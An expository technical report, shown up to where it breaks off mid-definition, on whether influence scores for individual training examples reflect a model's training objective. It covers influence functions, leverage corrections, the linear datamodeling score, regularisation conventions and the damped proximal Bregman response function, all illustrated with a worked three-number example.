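# Whether influence scores for single training examples reflect a neural network's training objective over the whole dataset

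## Training objectives, influence scores and three ways to compare them

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples contribute to what a machine learning model does. Suppose an image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs mistakes a photograph of a dog for a fish. An attribution tool gives each training image a number, its influence score, and lists the ten images with the highest scores as responsible for the error. But training adjusted the network's weights to lower an average error over all 50,000 images, not just those ten. The ten images may have caused the mistake, so that a classifier trained without them would recognise the dog, or they may only look like the dog.

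Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call inspecting the images a subjective and often unreliable way to judge influence scores, because visual similarity between two images does not fully capture how one affects the model's behaviour on the other. For example, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, studied a dog-and-fish classifier and found that some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

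Koh and Liang also constructed a case in which the list was right. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients and a logistic regression model, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 young children in the data, three had returned. They deleted 20 of the others, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The cause was harder to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Logistic regression is a favourable setting, though, because of the shape of its training objective.

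### The objective and the algorithm

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and zᵢ for the i-th of N training examples. The training objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + R(θ)

The per-example loss ℓ(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on example i. The regulariser R, usually a penalty on large weights, does not depend on any example. Many papers, including Koh and Liang's, fold R into the per-example losses. This does not change the minimum, but it gives every example a share of R, which matters when adding up the scores.

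The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J along each weight. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how fast those slopes change as the weights move. A valley in J is narrow where the curvature is strong and has a flat floor where the curvature is near zero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the contributions to the gradient from all N examples and the regulariser cancel. J is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex objective has no separate valleys, and a strictly convex one, whose graph has no straight stretches, has at most one minimum. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights is strictly convex. The objectives of deep networks are generally not convex.

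J defines what training should minimise but not how to minimise it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step against the gradient computed on a small batch of examples. J does not include the starting weights, the order of the batches, the step size or the stopping time. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the final weights as a function of the dataset, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the random choices of the run. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a network has more weights than training examples, J has many equally good minima, and the details of the optimisation determine which one a run reaches. Many runs also stop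 before reaching a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Anything calculated from the final weights can therefore depend on the run as well as on the objective.

### Changing the dataset

An influence score measures how a training example affects the value of a target function, f(θ). The target is often the loss on one test case, called the query, but it can also be the log-probability of the correct answer or the margin by which one answer beats the rest. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples for a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing. The ranking changed substantially when they changed only the target, from the query's loss to the model's raw output for it, even though they computed both sets of scores exactly.

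Influence scores also depend on how the data are changed. Adding ε·ℓ(z, θ) to the objective changes the weight of example z, and setting ε to −1/N removes the example. Most scores are based on the effect of a very small ε and extrapolate to full removal by assuming the effect is proportional to ε. Li and colleagues also found that exact removal and exact reweighting can rank the same examples differently.

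The direct way to measure the effect of removing a training example is to retrain the model without it. Retraining can start from the original initial weights (a cold start) or continue from the trained weights (a warm start). Both reach the same minimum if the objective is strictly convex, but they may reach different minima if many sets of weights minimise it equally well. On a quadratic objective, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point, so a warm start stays close to the existing model while a cold start may end far from it. The two methods can therefore give different estimates of the example's effect, even though both minimise the same changed objective.

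### Three families of score

Gradient similarity is the simplest of these scores. It is the dot product of the target's gradient and the gradient of one example's loss, and it estimates how a single training step on that example alone would change the target. Other training examples affect the score only through the weights at which the gradients are computed.

Influence functions bring the rest of the dataset in through the Hessian. With θ̂ for the weights at the minimum, the estimated change in the target when example z goes is

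(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If f is the query's loss, a positive value means that removal would raise the loss, so the example was helping. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, like Koh and Liang, print the formula with a minus sign and without the 1/N, since they describe adding weight to an example; for them a negative value marks a helpful one.

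The Hessian is an average over the whole training set, and Koh and Liang interpret its inverse, H⁻¹, as a measure of the other examples' resistance to the removal of this one. An example gets a large score if it pulls the weights in a direction that barely changes the loss on the others. They tested the importance of H⁻¹ on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image scored as helpful, but when they included it, many of those images scored as harmful.

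The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the Hessian H is invertible. For deep networks, practitioners usually make H invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

The remaining family of methods follows the training run. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), scores an example by adding up the fall in the query's loss at each step that used it. Other methods differentiate through the training steps. The most exact version computes a metagradient, the derivative of the trained model's behaviour with respect to the weights given to the training examples. Unlike the influence function, methods in this family can account for when an example appeared in training.

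Two tools can therefore produce different lists without being in conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step, on a convex model where a poor fit to a minimum affected neither ranking. Of the three families, only the influence function has a formula based solely on the objective and its minimum.

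Influence functions are much older than deep learning. Statisticians studying linear regression wanted to know how far one outlier could move a fitted line. With ordinary least squares, it can move the line any distance, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 already contained the idea of changing a data point's weight by a tiny amount. Hampel's 1974 paper made the influence function a standard tool of robust statistics, and Cook, from 1977, turned similar reasoning into diagnostics for regression. The datasets were tiny. In 1980, for example, Cook and Weisberg fitted 10 parameters to 24 data points. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Koh and Liang with bringing the method to deep learning in 2017. Their contribution was largely computational. They approximated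 the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without computing H explicitly, and could then handle 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters.

### Prediction, sum and stability

Three tests bear on whether scores agree with the objective.

The prediction test checks whether the scores predict the result of training on a changed dataset. Researchers remove examples, retrain the network, measure the target and compare it with the prediction. This test comes closest to the plain meaning of "responsible". Its main drawback is the computation required, since every comparison needs at least one new training run.

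The sum test checks whether the scores of all training examples add up to a quantity known independently. The idealised form of TracIn, with one training example per step, passes by construction. If the query's loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 during training, the scores add up to exactly 2.2. Passing is weak evidence by itself, because a tool that gave each of the N examples a score of 2.2/N would also pass.

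The stability test requires the scores to be the same for every run that minimises the same objective. Hammoudeh and Lowd list the model architecture, the training algorithm, the full training set and the random seed as things that can alter an example's influence, sometimes significantly. Of these, only the architecture and the training set are part of J, so a score that changes with the algorithm or the seed describes something besides the objective. However, a stable score does not necessarily reflect the objective. For example, a score based only on how similar two photographs are, pixel by pixel, would be perfectly stable and might have nothing to do with training.

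A method can predict the results of retraining well without giving stable scores. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from randomness between runs, which the data can't explain. They eliminate the random part by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, then try to predict how that specific model would have turned out on other data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes similar retraining checks, which resume from a stored state of the optimiser and keep the data order. These are valid tests of prediction, and much more precise than tests that include the randomness between runs. But they hold constant exactly what the stability test varies, so a method could predict one run almost perfectly and still produce a different list of ten images for the next seed.

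### Correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually report the prediction test as a correlation between predicted and observed changes. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two series by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the predictions are in the right order. For predictions of 1, 2 and 3 and observed values of 1, 2 and 100, Spearman gives 1 and Pearson about 0.87. Koh and Liang tested their scores on a small convolutional network by removing each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continuing training from the trained weights. They reported a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This warm-start result applies to cold starts only to the extent that both kinds of retraining produce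 similar changes.

The most common measure today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues. It builds on datamodels, a 2022 technique that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises as training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. To compute the LDS of an attribution method, one draws random subsets of a fixed size, say half the training set, retrains the model on each, and records the target, preferably averaged over several seeds. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, signed so that a positive score means the example's presence raises the target. The LDS for a single query is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes across the subsets, and the overall LDS is the average over many queries.

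Take four training examples A, B, C and D with scores 3, 2, 1 and −1, and four subsets of two (the numbers are invented):

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Target after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

One neighbouring pair is out of order, so the LDS is 0.8. The Pearson version would be 0.88. In practice the gap is much smaller. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the two versions in 220 settings and found differences of at most about 0.02.

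Vary and colleagues also explain why good influence scores can still get a mediocre LDS. Retraining twice on the same subset gives two different outputs, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. If the noise variance is λ times the variance that comes from changing the subset, then averaging R seeds per subset divides the true Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/R). The median λ was 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so perfect scores would reach only about 0.77 with the usual five seeds. On a text classification task with a λ of 0.19, they would reach 0.98. Raw LDS values from different tasks are therefore hard to compare. Using too few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation. With a correction for this bias, Vary and colleagues got as much accuracy from 32 subsets as from 96 without it.

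The LDS has two limitations that more seeds and subsets do not fix. First, it ignores the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by 100 leaves the LDS at 0.8, so a tool can order the subsets perfectly and still be wrong a hundredfold about the size of the effects. Second, it tests the assumption that scores can be added together, as well as the scores themselves. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group's score is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of its average contribution over every order in which the groups could be added. By symmetry each group gets 1/4, so every pair sums to 1/2, yet four of the six possible pairs succeed and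 two fail. The predictions for the pairs are all equal, so they cannot be correlated with the outcomes and the LDS is undefined, even though every score is exactly right.

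## What can be proved when the objective is convex and fully minimised

For linear and logistic regression, short derivations connect the score of one training example to the objective over the whole dataset. They give the influence function and its error, the sum of all the scores, and the relation between an example's influence on its own loss and the loss on new data. The derivations require the objective to have a single minimum, which convexity alone does not guarantee. If a straight line separates two classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty can always lower its loss by making the weights larger, so it never reaches a minimum. Least squares with more features than examples has infinitely many minima. Adding a squared penalty on the weights gives both objectives a single minimum.

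Most of what follows uses one small example, a model that fits a single number θ to the data 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − y)² on each data point y. Without a regulariser, J is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 3.

### Deriving the influence function

Give the loss on one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves, so the best weights become a function of ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ)

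At ε = 0 this is the old minimum θ̂, and at ε = −1/N the example has gone. The gradient is zero at every one of these minima:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Since the left side stays at zero as ε varies, its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. Both the factor ε and the weights θ(ε) vary, so the chain and product rules give

[∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇²ℓ(z, θ(ε))]·θ′(ε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the bracket is just the Hessian H, and solving for θ′ gives

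θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

When z is removed, the predicted change in the weights is this slope times −1/N, which equals (1/N)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, the target f should then change by (1/N)·∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂), which is the influence function.

The derivation assumes that θ(ε) exists and varies smoothly. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) derives this from the implicit function theorem, which requires the matrix of derivatives, here H, to be invertible. The derivation is exact up to and including the slope. The last step is approximate because it follows a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/N.

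In the three-number example, the gradient of each loss is θ − y, so at θ = 3 the gradients are 2, 1 and −3. Each loss has second derivative 1, so H = 1. With θ itself as the target, the predicted changes on removing 1, 2 and 6 are +2/3, +1/3 and −1. Retraining gives the mean of the two remaining numbers, which is 4, 3.5 or 1.5, so the true changes are +1, +1/2 and −3/2. The predictions have the right signs and order, but each is only two thirds of the true change.

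### Leverage

The predictions are too small because removing an example also removes its curvature. Each of the three losses contributes 1/3 to H, so removing one leaves only 2/3, and the minimum moves further than it would if the curvature were still 1. Dividing by 2/3 instead of 1 makes the predictions exactly 1, 1/2 and −3/2.

This correction is one step of Newton's method on the changed objective, starting from the old minimum and using the Hessian of the remaining examples. If the objective is quadratic, this step reaches the new minimum, so the prediction is exact. The correction generally requires a new inverse Hessian for each removal, whereas the influence function uses the same one for every removal.

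Linear and logistic regression have a shortcut. If an example has features x, its gradient is a multiple of x and its matrix of second derivatives is s·xxᵀ. Here s is 1 for the squared loss above and p(1 − p) for a logistic regression that gives the example probability p. The Newton step then equals the influence function's prediction divided by 1 − h, where

h = (s/N)·xᵀH⁻¹x

Statisticians call h the leverage of the example. It is the example's share, between 0 and 1, of the curvature in the direction the weights move when the example is removed. In the three-number example every h is 1/3, so the ratio of predicted to true change is 1 − 1/3. Without a regulariser, all the leverages add up to the number of weights d, so their average is d/N. With 10 weights and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001, which is too small to matter much. But an example with leverage 0.9 has ten times the effect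 that the influence function predicts.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed dividing by 1 − h as a routine correction. They trained logistic regressions with a mild squared penalty on fixed numerical features of images, e-mails and sound recordings, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The uncorrected predictions typically underestimated the changes that retraining produced, while the corrected ones matched them closely. One dataset, photographs of dogs and fish, had 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples. There, the uncorrected predictions became accurate only under a strong penalty, whose curvature does not change when examples are removed.

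Influence scores rank examples correctly when their leverages are equal, as in the three-number example, but can misrank them when the leverages differ. For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1) and (2, 0), again with half the squared error as the loss. The best slope is 0.2, and the points have leverages of 0.2 and 0.8. According to the influence function, removing the first point lowers the slope by 0.16 and removing the second raises it by 0.16, so the two points are equally important. Refitting the line shows that removing the first point actually lowers the slope by 0.2, while removing the second raises it by 0.8.

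The full formula of TRAK, Park and colleagues' attribution method, has a denominator of this kind, but they left it out in practice because it made little difference to performance. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied the full version for models with fewer weights than examples. They proved that its one-step approximation to removal adds only a small error. For an example's influence on itself, the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√N. TRAK's other shortcuts, which replace the model with a linear one and compress its gradients, can distort the exact ranking much more.

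For logistic regression, the Newton step is only approximate because the Hessian changes as the weights move. Older proofs of its accuracy assumed that the curvature stays above some positive level for all values of the weights, which often fails even for convex problems. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, assume only that the curvature stays above such a level near the step and that the Hessian varies smoothly there. They also calculate the errors for logistic regression with N examples and d random Gaussian features, where d is much smaller than √N. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the error is about d/N² for the Newton step and d√d/N² for the influence function, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

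In this setting, removing one example moves the weights by about √d/N. Relative to that change, the error is about √d/N for the Newton step and d/N, the average leverage, for the influence function. With 100 features and a million examples, these relative errors are roughly 0.00001 and 0.0001, so single scores are a very good guide to the effect of removing one example from the objective. Bae and colleagues also found that influence scores closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression.

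### Why the scores add up to zero

Without a regulariser, the condition for a minimum is that the per-example gradients cancel:

Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0

Each influence score is the same row of numbers, (1/N)·∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹, times one of these gradients. The sum of the scores is therefore that row times the sum of the gradients. Because the gradients sum to zero, the scores also sum to zero for every target. In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0.

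*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* states this identity for any estimate that solves an equation of the same form. Its main illustration is a microcredit trial with about 16,500 households, in which a regression put the effect of access to credit on business profit at −4.55 dollars per two weeks. One household had a score of 4.95, so removing it should have changed the estimate to about +0.40. Refitting without that household gave 0.4. Because the scores sum to zero, those of all the other households add up to −4.95, which means that, to first order, this household lowered the estimate by as much as all the others together raised it.

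At the minimum, the rest of the data balances each example's pull on the model, so the influence scores sum to zero. They therefore cannot be read as shares of the model's behaviour, such as 3% of a prediction. By contrast, the idealised scores of *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* do divide up a total, the fall in the query's loss.

The zero sum does not test the inverse Hessian, because any other fixed matrix in its place would also give zero, as would plain gradient similarity, which uses no such matrix. The sum does show whether training has reached a minimum. If training in the three-number example had stopped early, at θ = 2.5, the gradients would be 1.5, 0.5 and −3.5, and the scores would add up to −1/2. That is the remaining distance to the minimum, with its sign reversed.

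The cancellation also applies to slopes, not to the changes from actually removing examples. In the three-number example, these changes happen to add up to zero because the leverages are equal. For the line through two points, they are −0.2 and +0.8, which add up to 0.6.

### The regulariser's share

With a regulariser, the per-example gradients no longer cancel among themselves. Their average has to balance the gradient of R, so it equals −∇R(θ̂). The scores then add up to

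−∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇R(θ̂)

This quantity is the regulariser's contribution. The derivation works for R just as it does for an example's loss, and the predicted effect of dropping R is the same quantity with the opposite sign. The examples' scores and the regulariser's score therefore sum to zero.

Adding the penalty ¼θ² to the three-number example moves the minimum from 3 to 2, raises H from 1 to 3/2, and changes the gradients of the three losses to 1, 0 and −4. The predicted changes are 2/9, 0 and −8/9, which sum to −2/3. This equals −1/H times the gradient of the penalty, which is 1 at θ = 2. Dropping the penalty should therefore raise θ by 2/3. It actually raises θ by 1, back to 3, so the straight-line approximation underestimates the change here too.

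Bae and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, include the regularisation penalty in each example's loss. Removing one of the three numbers therefore also removes a third of the penalty, which gives the same result as averaging the loss over the other two and leaving the penalty unchanged. The table compares the three cases.

| Example removed | No penalty: predicted | No penalty: true | Penalty kept whole: predicted | Penalty kept whole: true | Penalty shared out: predicted | Penalty shared out: true |
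|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/9 | 2/7 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 6 | −1 | −3/2 | −8/9 | −8/7 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −6/7 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing out the penalty restores the zero sum but changes the scores. The data point 2 has no influence if the penalty stays whole, but some if it is shared out. Both answers are correct for the removal they describe, so a sum of scores means little unless the reader knows which convention the paper follows. The table also shows that adding a penalty and keeping it whole lowers the leverage from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises the predictions from 2/3 to 7/9 of the true changes.

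Like a penalty, damping adds to the Hessian's diagonal, but it changes only the calculated scores, not the trained model. In the unpenalised example, damping of ½ also raises H from 1 to 3/2, which shrinks the scores by a third. The minimum stays at 3, so the gradients still cancel and the scores still add up to zero.

### Self-influence and the generalisation gap

The self-influence of an example is its influence on its own loss. Putting ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) in place of ∇f in the formula gives the predicted rise in that loss when the example goes:

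(1/N)·∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)

At a minimum with an invertible Hessian this is never negative. To average it over all the examples, let C be the average outer product of the per-example gradients:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)ᵀ

The average self-influence is then (1/N)·Tr(H⁻¹C), where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

This average rise in loss on removed examples is related to the generalisation gap. Each removed example is new data for the model trained without it, so the average compares the loss on unseen data with the loss on training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives an exact version for classification errors. Averaged over random datasets, the drop in accuracy on an example when it is removed equals the error on new data after training on N − 1 examples, minus the training error after training on N. The difference between N − 1 and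 N examples is usually negligible. This result holds for every learning algorithm, even without convexity, but it applies to retraining without the example. Convexity and a full minimum matter when influence scores replace retraining.

Kei Takeuchi derived the same expression in 1976 as an estimate of the generalisation gap. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, write it as (1/N)·Tr(H⁻¹C), as this report does, but average H and C over the true distribution of the data. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, omit the 1/N because they define the bias as N times the gap. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model can represent the true distribution, then H and C are equal and the trace is the number of weights, d. The gap is then d/N, which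 is the basis of Akaike's older criterion. Otherwise the trace acts as an effective number of parameters.

In the unpenalised example, the squared gradients are 4, 1 and 9. Their average, C, is 14/3, and the average self-influence is 14/9, or about 1.56. When the model is retrained without 1, 2 or 6, its loss on the omitted example rises by 2.5, 0.625 or 5.625 respectively. The average rise is about 2.92, much larger than the average self-influence.

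The approximation is poor because one point out of three is a large part of the data. Each removal moves θ 1.5 times as far as predicted, which explains a little over half of the shortfall. The rest arises because the loss curves upwards over that distance, while the influence function approximates it with a straight line. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. For a mean fitted to 100 numbers, the true average rise exceeds the prediction by about 1.5%, whatever the numbers are.

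Both figures only approximate the generalisation gap. If the numbers are random draws from a distribution with variance σ², the expected gap for a fitted mean is exactly σ²/N. The usual unbiased estimate of the variance from 1, 2 and 6 is 7, so the estimated gap is 7/3, or about 2.33. Self-influence is lower because it measures the spread around a mean fitted to the same three points, while removal is higher because it tests models fitted to only two.

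A regulariser complicates the connection. In the penalised example the gradients 1, 0 and −4 average −1, so C includes the square of that average as well as the spread of the gradients around it, but only the spread contributes to the expected gap. Naganuma and colleagues accordingly note that the generalised information criterion, a different formula, is technically the right one for penalised objectives.

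### Where networks break the assumptions

These results do not all need the same assumptions.

| Result | Unique minimum | Invertible Hessian | Training to convergence | One term per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function predicts retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores add up to zero (no regulariser) | No | No, any fixed matrix will do | Yes | Yes |
| Scores add up to the regulariser's share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
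| Average self-influence approximates the gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last result also needs independent examples, and many of them relative to the effective number of parameters.

Neural networks can violate all of these assumptions. Naganuma and colleagues point out that swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its outputs, so a minimum is never unique. They argue that the conditions for Takeuchi's formula hold again in extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. In deep networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the objective's curvature along separate directions, are close to zero, so Thomas and colleagues discarded the small ones before inverting the Hessian. Many training runs stop before reaching a minimum, and some objectives have no separate term for each example.

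At any local minimum with an invertible Hessian, the same calculus gives the correct slope for how that minimum moves. If the minimum is unique, retraining is also guaranteed to end up there.

A singular Hessian is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on the quantity being predicted. Suppose the model in the unpenalised example predicts a + b, with two weights in place of θ. Every pair of weights that adds up to 3 is now a minimum, and H has no inverse. The objective still determines how a + b changes when a data point is removed, but it doesn't determine a or b individually, which depend on where training started. Damping of 0.01 makes H invertible, and the predicted change in a + b is only 0.5% below the influence function's original figure. The damped formula also predicts that a changes by half as much as the sum, but that value is no better supported by the objective than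 any other.

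## Retraining without one example

Leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one example, is the most literal form of the prediction test. Influence scores match its results closely for logistic regression but usually not for neural networks. They differ largely because the formula practitioners apply to networks no longer describes a change to the original training objective.

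### Early failures

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a small convolutional network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether other networks would show a similar correlation. They started with Iris, a set of flower measurements small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay (a squared penalty on the weights), the Spearman correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian was singular, so they had to damp it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

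They then tested networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, picked the 40 training images with the highest scores, and retrained without each one in turn. Retraining started from the trained weights and lasted 6% as long as the original training. On MNIST with weight decay, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.83 for one with 44,000 and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.46. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

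The individual figures are less certain than the general decline. Each describes a single test image, and on the smallest MNIST network the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images with ordinary scores instead of the highest ones. On ImageNet the retraining was unreliable. Two more passes over the complete training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which can hide the effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million.

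Basu and colleagues attributed the failures partly to the strong curvature of deep networks, which makes a straight-line approximation inaccurate. When Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), they still considered the cause unclear.

### From retraining to the formula in five steps

Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch by changing leave-one-out retraining one step at a time until it became the influence function. Each step replaces the objective, the starting weights or the method of solving for the minimum. In the table, θ₀ is the original initial weights and θₛ is the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum. The divergence Dᵢ and the matrix G are explained below.

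| Procedure | Quantity to minimise | Start | Name of the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | J(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) | θ₀ | |
| Warm start | J(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) | θₛ | Warm-start gap |
| Warm start with damping | J(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | ½(θ − θₛ)ᵀG(θ − θₛ) − (1/N)·∇ℓ(z, θₛ)ᵀθ + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | Linearisation error |
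| Computed score | The same, solved approximately | θₛ | Solver error |

Subtracting (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) removes example z from the average in J. The warm start changes only where retraining begins, while the next two steps change the quantity being minimised. Bae and colleagues therefore call the first three differences gaps and the last two errors, since the last two are inaccuracies in calculating the PBRF.

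The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Bae and colleagues approximated it with LiSSA, an algorithm that adds up the terms of a series and stops early.

### Damping keeps the weights close

The damping constant λ looks like a numerical repair, but it also has an exact meaning as a change to the objective. Suppose that training has reached a minimum θ̂, and that retraining with a fraction ε of example z taken away must pay a penalty for leaving θ̂. At the new minimum,

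∇J(θ(ε)) − ε·∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) + λ(θ(ε) − θ̂) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

(H + λI)·θ′(0) = ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

where I is the identity matrix. Solving for θ′(0) puts (H + λI)⁻¹ where the undamped formula has H⁻¹. The damped score is therefore the correct slope for an objective with the extra term (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while this penalty pulls them towards the trained model.

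In the three-number example, removing the 6 moves the minimum from 3 to 1.5, a change of −1.5. With λ = ½, retraining under the proximity penalty moves it only to about 2.14, a change of −0.86, and the damped influence function predicts −0.67. The penalty therefore accounts for about three quarters of the apparent error, which is the gap between −0.67 and −1.5.

Damping multiplies the predicted movement along a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ), so it shrinks the movement more where the curvature is lower. With λ = 0.001, the value in most of Bae and colleagues' experiments, damping removes only 0.1% of the movement along a direction with curvature 1, half at curvature 0.001, and 99% at curvature 0.00001. Most directions in a deep network are nearly flat, so damping removes most of the predicted movement along them. The data also constrain the weights least along these directions, and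 retraining can move the weights furthest there.

Bae and colleagues suggest that the penalty can also be understood as early stopping. On quadratic objectives, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to penalising distance from the starting parameters, so a damped score roughly describes the effect of a short period of retraining from the existing model.

Damping does not always fix the original Hessian, because at a typical stopping point the Hessian also has negative eigenvalues. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) describes a residual network where the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while typical regularisation was around 0.0001. Practitioners therefore often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats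 the outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The remaining change to the objective deals with training that stopped early. Suppose training in the three-number example stopped at θ = 2.5. If we delete the 2 and continue training, the model moves to 3.5, a change of +1. Half of that change would have happened without the deletion, because continuing to train on all three numbers would have moved the model to 3.

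Bae and colleagues remove this drift by replacing J with a quantity that the trained model already minimises. Write gᵢ(θ) for the network's output on example i, tᵢ for its label and L for the loss as a function of the two. The Bregman divergence is

Dᵢ(θ) = L(gᵢ(θ), tᵢ) − L(gᵢ(θₛ), tᵢ) − ∇L(gᵢ(θₛ), tᵢ)ᵀ(gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θₛ))

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the output. In words, one draws the tangent to the loss curve at the trained model's output, then measures how far the curve rises above that tangent at the new output. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed.

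For half the squared error, the formula reduces to ½(gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θₛ))², which does not contain the label. The label also cancels for cross-entropy. If the trained model gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a dog, lowering this to 60% adds about 0.02 to the divergence, whether or not the photograph shows a dog. The same change would reduce the original training loss by about 0.29 if the photograph showed something else. The average divergence therefore has the same form as the training loss, but with the trained model's predictions in place of the labels.

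The PBRF is the set of weights that minimises

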